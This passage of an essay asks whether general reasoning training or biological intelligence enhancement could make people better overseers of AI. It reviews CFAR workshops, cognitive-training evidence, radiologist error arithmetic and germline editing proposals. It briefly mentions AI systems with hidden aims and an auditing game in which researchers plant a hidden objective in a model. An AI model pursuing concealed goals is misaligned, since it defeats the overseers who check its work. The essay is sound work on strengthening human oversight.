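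Keys found no significant change in biased or faulty reasoning, but the study had little chance of detecting one. On three of the four measures, the participants as a group showed no clear bias to begin with. The fourth was a puzzle that asks whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, when Jack is looking at Anne, Anne is looking at George, Jack is married and George isn't. The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Half of the participants got the puzzle before the workshop, and 34% of them solved it. The other half got it afterwards, and 43% solved it. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 450 people in each half, and Keys had about 60. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* argues that a big improvement in thinking should also raise scores on Raven's Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning that Keys's survey didn't include.

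In *Comment reply* (2022), Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, offered what she describes as a guess at why it achieved less than she had hoped. In her account, CFAR kept lessons that the staff found convincing and that participants liked and seemed changed by, but did too little to check whether the lessons helped anyone with a problem outside the workshop. Such checks are slow and their results unpredictable, so instructors who skip them can more easily produce lessons that people enjoy. Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep the lessons tied to reality. But finding out whether a technique made AI any safer took too long, while CFAR could quickly see whether it persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

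Salamon's main example is an exercise called internal double crux, in which a person holds a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they expect to happen. She based it partly on the way mathematicians work at a proven theorem until it also feels obvious. She featured it prominently in the workshops, largely because it often convinced people about AI risk. A man she calls Bob, who had burnt out on AI safety work, used it to settle his doubts, went back to the work, and burnt out again about a year later. Salamon now thinks the exercise often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe, which is close to the opposite of what a course for overseers should do.

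If she is right, CFAR's experience is better evidence about how to run such a programme than about whether anyone can teach people to think. Arnold insists on exercises with clear answers, which deals with part of the problem. But he, too, had little except ratings and prices with which to judge his own four-day workshop.

Arnold also commissioned niplav's review, *Transfer Learning in Humans*, which scores each piece of advice by how important niplav judges it to be. Seeking feedback on both methods and results gets 8, and interviewing experts gets 7. The review has two suggestions for problems without experts, and both score lower. Looking for practical knowledge in related fields, the closer the better, gets 4. The mathematician George Pólya's method of understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back gets 3. niplav found only three studies of Pólya's method,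 all on school mathematics in Indonesia, and one reported an effect so large that niplav found it hard to believe.

Even a 4 for related fields weakens the case for general training, because it means there is an alternative. People who will look for hidden aims in an AI could learn from fraud investigators or computer security testers. They could also practise on staged failures such as Anthropic's auditing game, in which the researchers knew the answer because they had planted the problem.

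### Does the evidence on cognitive training apply to overseers?

Critics of general training often reason from the trials of memory exercises, chess and music. These did not make people better at unrelated tasks, so a general course won't make overseers better at oversight. The inference depends on four assumptions:

1. Overseers respond to training much as the people in the trials did.
2. The courses and tests in the trials were similar enough to what overseers would take and do.
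3. A gain too small for a trial to detect is too small to matter.
4. Oversight tasks have too little in common for habits to carry from one to another.

Overseers may respond to training differently from the study participants, who were mostly students, children and older adults, because employers choose overseers and pay them to care about the result. niplav suspects that many techniques would work much better with motivated people, but did not test this. The limited evidence so far gives little sign that training helps professionals more. The European risk analysts improved on questions about bias by about as much as students did, and the Australian agency staff gained nothing from their course. The forecasting volunteers were keen and gained from an hour of training, but nobody gave the same training to people who weren't keen. Careful selection could even shrink the benefit, since people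 chosen for good judgment may already have the habits a course would teach.

The assumption about courses is weak for the training Arnold proposes. He teaches explicit habits, so lessons in reasoning are a better guide to its effects than memory exercises, and those lessons do produce modest gains where a rule applies. He also objects that IQ tests allow at most a couple of minutes per question, which leaves no time for planning. He suspects that people also have a "slow intelligence", visible only on problems that take a clever person an hour or more, and that training could improve it. This is a guess, and he thinks it would be very expensive to test. If he is right, the training would be much more useful to someone with weeks to search a model for a hidden objective than to someone with 15 seconds per answer.

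Small gains could matter if they apply to enough decisions. Suppose a group of radiologists checks a million AI readings a year, of which 50,000 are wrong, and an eight-hour course raises the share of errors they catch from 50% to 51%. They would catch 500 more errors a year. At 50 scans a day each, the work takes about 90 radiologists, so the course would use around 720 hours, or about an hour and a half for each extra error caught in the first year. That time would be well spent if the errors were missed haemorrhages.

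But a large number of decisions also multiplies any harm. If the course also led the radiologists to overturn an extra 0.1% of the correct readings, they would make 950 new mistakes. If the course had no effect, more decisions would not make it useful. A simple trial would need about 17,400 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.03 standard deviations, the average for cognitive training, so a hospital could never tell whether the course was helping. It would also have to consider what the radiologists would gain from spending the same 720 hours practicing on the tool's known errors.

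The fourth assumption may be the easiest to challenge. Some habits seem useful in overseeing almost any AI: starting from how often the system has been right, forming a view before reading its explanation, considering what would be different if the answer were wrong, and choosing which outputs to check more closely. Under the common-elements account, training in these habits could transfer between tasks that share them. *Accelerated Expertise*, the book on military training that niplav reviewed, describes a similar step from diagnosing faults in process control to diagnosing them in telecommunication networks. It calls this far transfer and recommends varied practice and explicit analysis of errors to encourage it.

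The evidence is mixed. Forecasting training helped with questions on many subjects, though the volunteers always did the same kind of task. niplav looked for research on whether skill at forecasting one subject carries over to another and found none. In the spacecraft experiment, people who had learned to watch for missed faults were no better at catching false diagnoses by the same machine. This suggests that a habit such as "ask what you would see if this were wrong" doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of error, and that people need to practise it on several kinds.

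Nobody seems to have trained people to oversee an AI on one task and then tested them on another. Such a trial would not be very difficult to run. Half of a group of lawyers could practise finding errors in AI summaries of contracts, with feedback, while the other half spent the same hours studying contract law. Both groups would then check AI memos about court cases, which they would all know enough law to do. If the lawyers who had practised caught more errors without rejecting more good memos, the most likely reason would be that their habits of oversight had carried over to the new task.

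### Making people more intelligent

Some writers on AI risk have concluded that no course could be enough, and that humanity should try to raise intelligence biologically. They have in mind the researchers who would have to work out how to make a superhuman AI safe, rather than everyone who checks an AI's work.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that making AI safe will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available. He doesn't think better methods of thinking would be enough, because nobody can see or fully understand what happens when a person thinks, so people can't reliably copy, examine or repair one another's methods. He dismisses brain training as "weaksauce". He wants to create many people whose mental ability is seven standard deviations above average,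 a level he estimates one person in a trillion reaches.

He discusses brain implants, transplanted neurons and gene editing in adults, but expects the method that works to be germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. Genetic scores already explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about √0.12, or roughly a third. Raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations should then raise expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

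That is a huge increase, but still far below seven. If the children varied as much as other people do, only about one in 9,000 would reach Benson-Tilsen's goal, unless their parents were exceptional. The calculation also assumes that the variants cause the differences in IQ, but some may just be more common in families that give children other advantages. And no one fully knows how to put an edited cell into the chemical state that a healthy embryo needs, which Benson-Tilsen calls the main bottleneck.

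*Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason closer to the problem of oversight. People working on AI safety can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right, just as alchemists couldn't tell that they didn't know how to make gold. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would. They would rather rely on smarter humans than smarter AIs, because enhanced people would still have ordinary human feelings and motives.

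The hope is that general training could produce capable overseers who don't exist yet. Among people today, general ability is a rather weak guide to who can catch an AI's mistakes. When people questioned a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects, for example, numeracy predicted success only modestly. But the tests were short and nobody in the study had Einstein's ability, so the result doesn't rule out a large benefit at that level.

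A more immediate objection is that the plan may take too long, since a child born in 2027 would not turn 20 until 2047. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced researchers might need decades and could not win a race against AI companies, so they want governments to stop the race first. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, and argues that delaying AI helps only if people use the delay to find a way out. Anyone who doubts that governments will halt AI development for decades has little reason to count on this plan.

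Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, partly because the brain has already developed. Delivering the edits to enough brain cells is also hard, and the editing tools can damage DNA. Natural selection would probably have found any simple change that made people cleverer without drawbacks, so the changes that remain may have some. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of those drawbacks, such as a brain that needs more food, hardly matter now.

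Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that people could reasonably fear that a small enhanced group in charge of creating superintelligence would seize power. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. They are very unsure the plan would work and present it as one of several that deserve investment.

A baby can't consent to this. Benson-Tilsen answers that the same methods could make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. But that assumes the methods work as intended from the start, and the first children would suffer from any mistakes. They might also grow up with no interest in the alignment problem.
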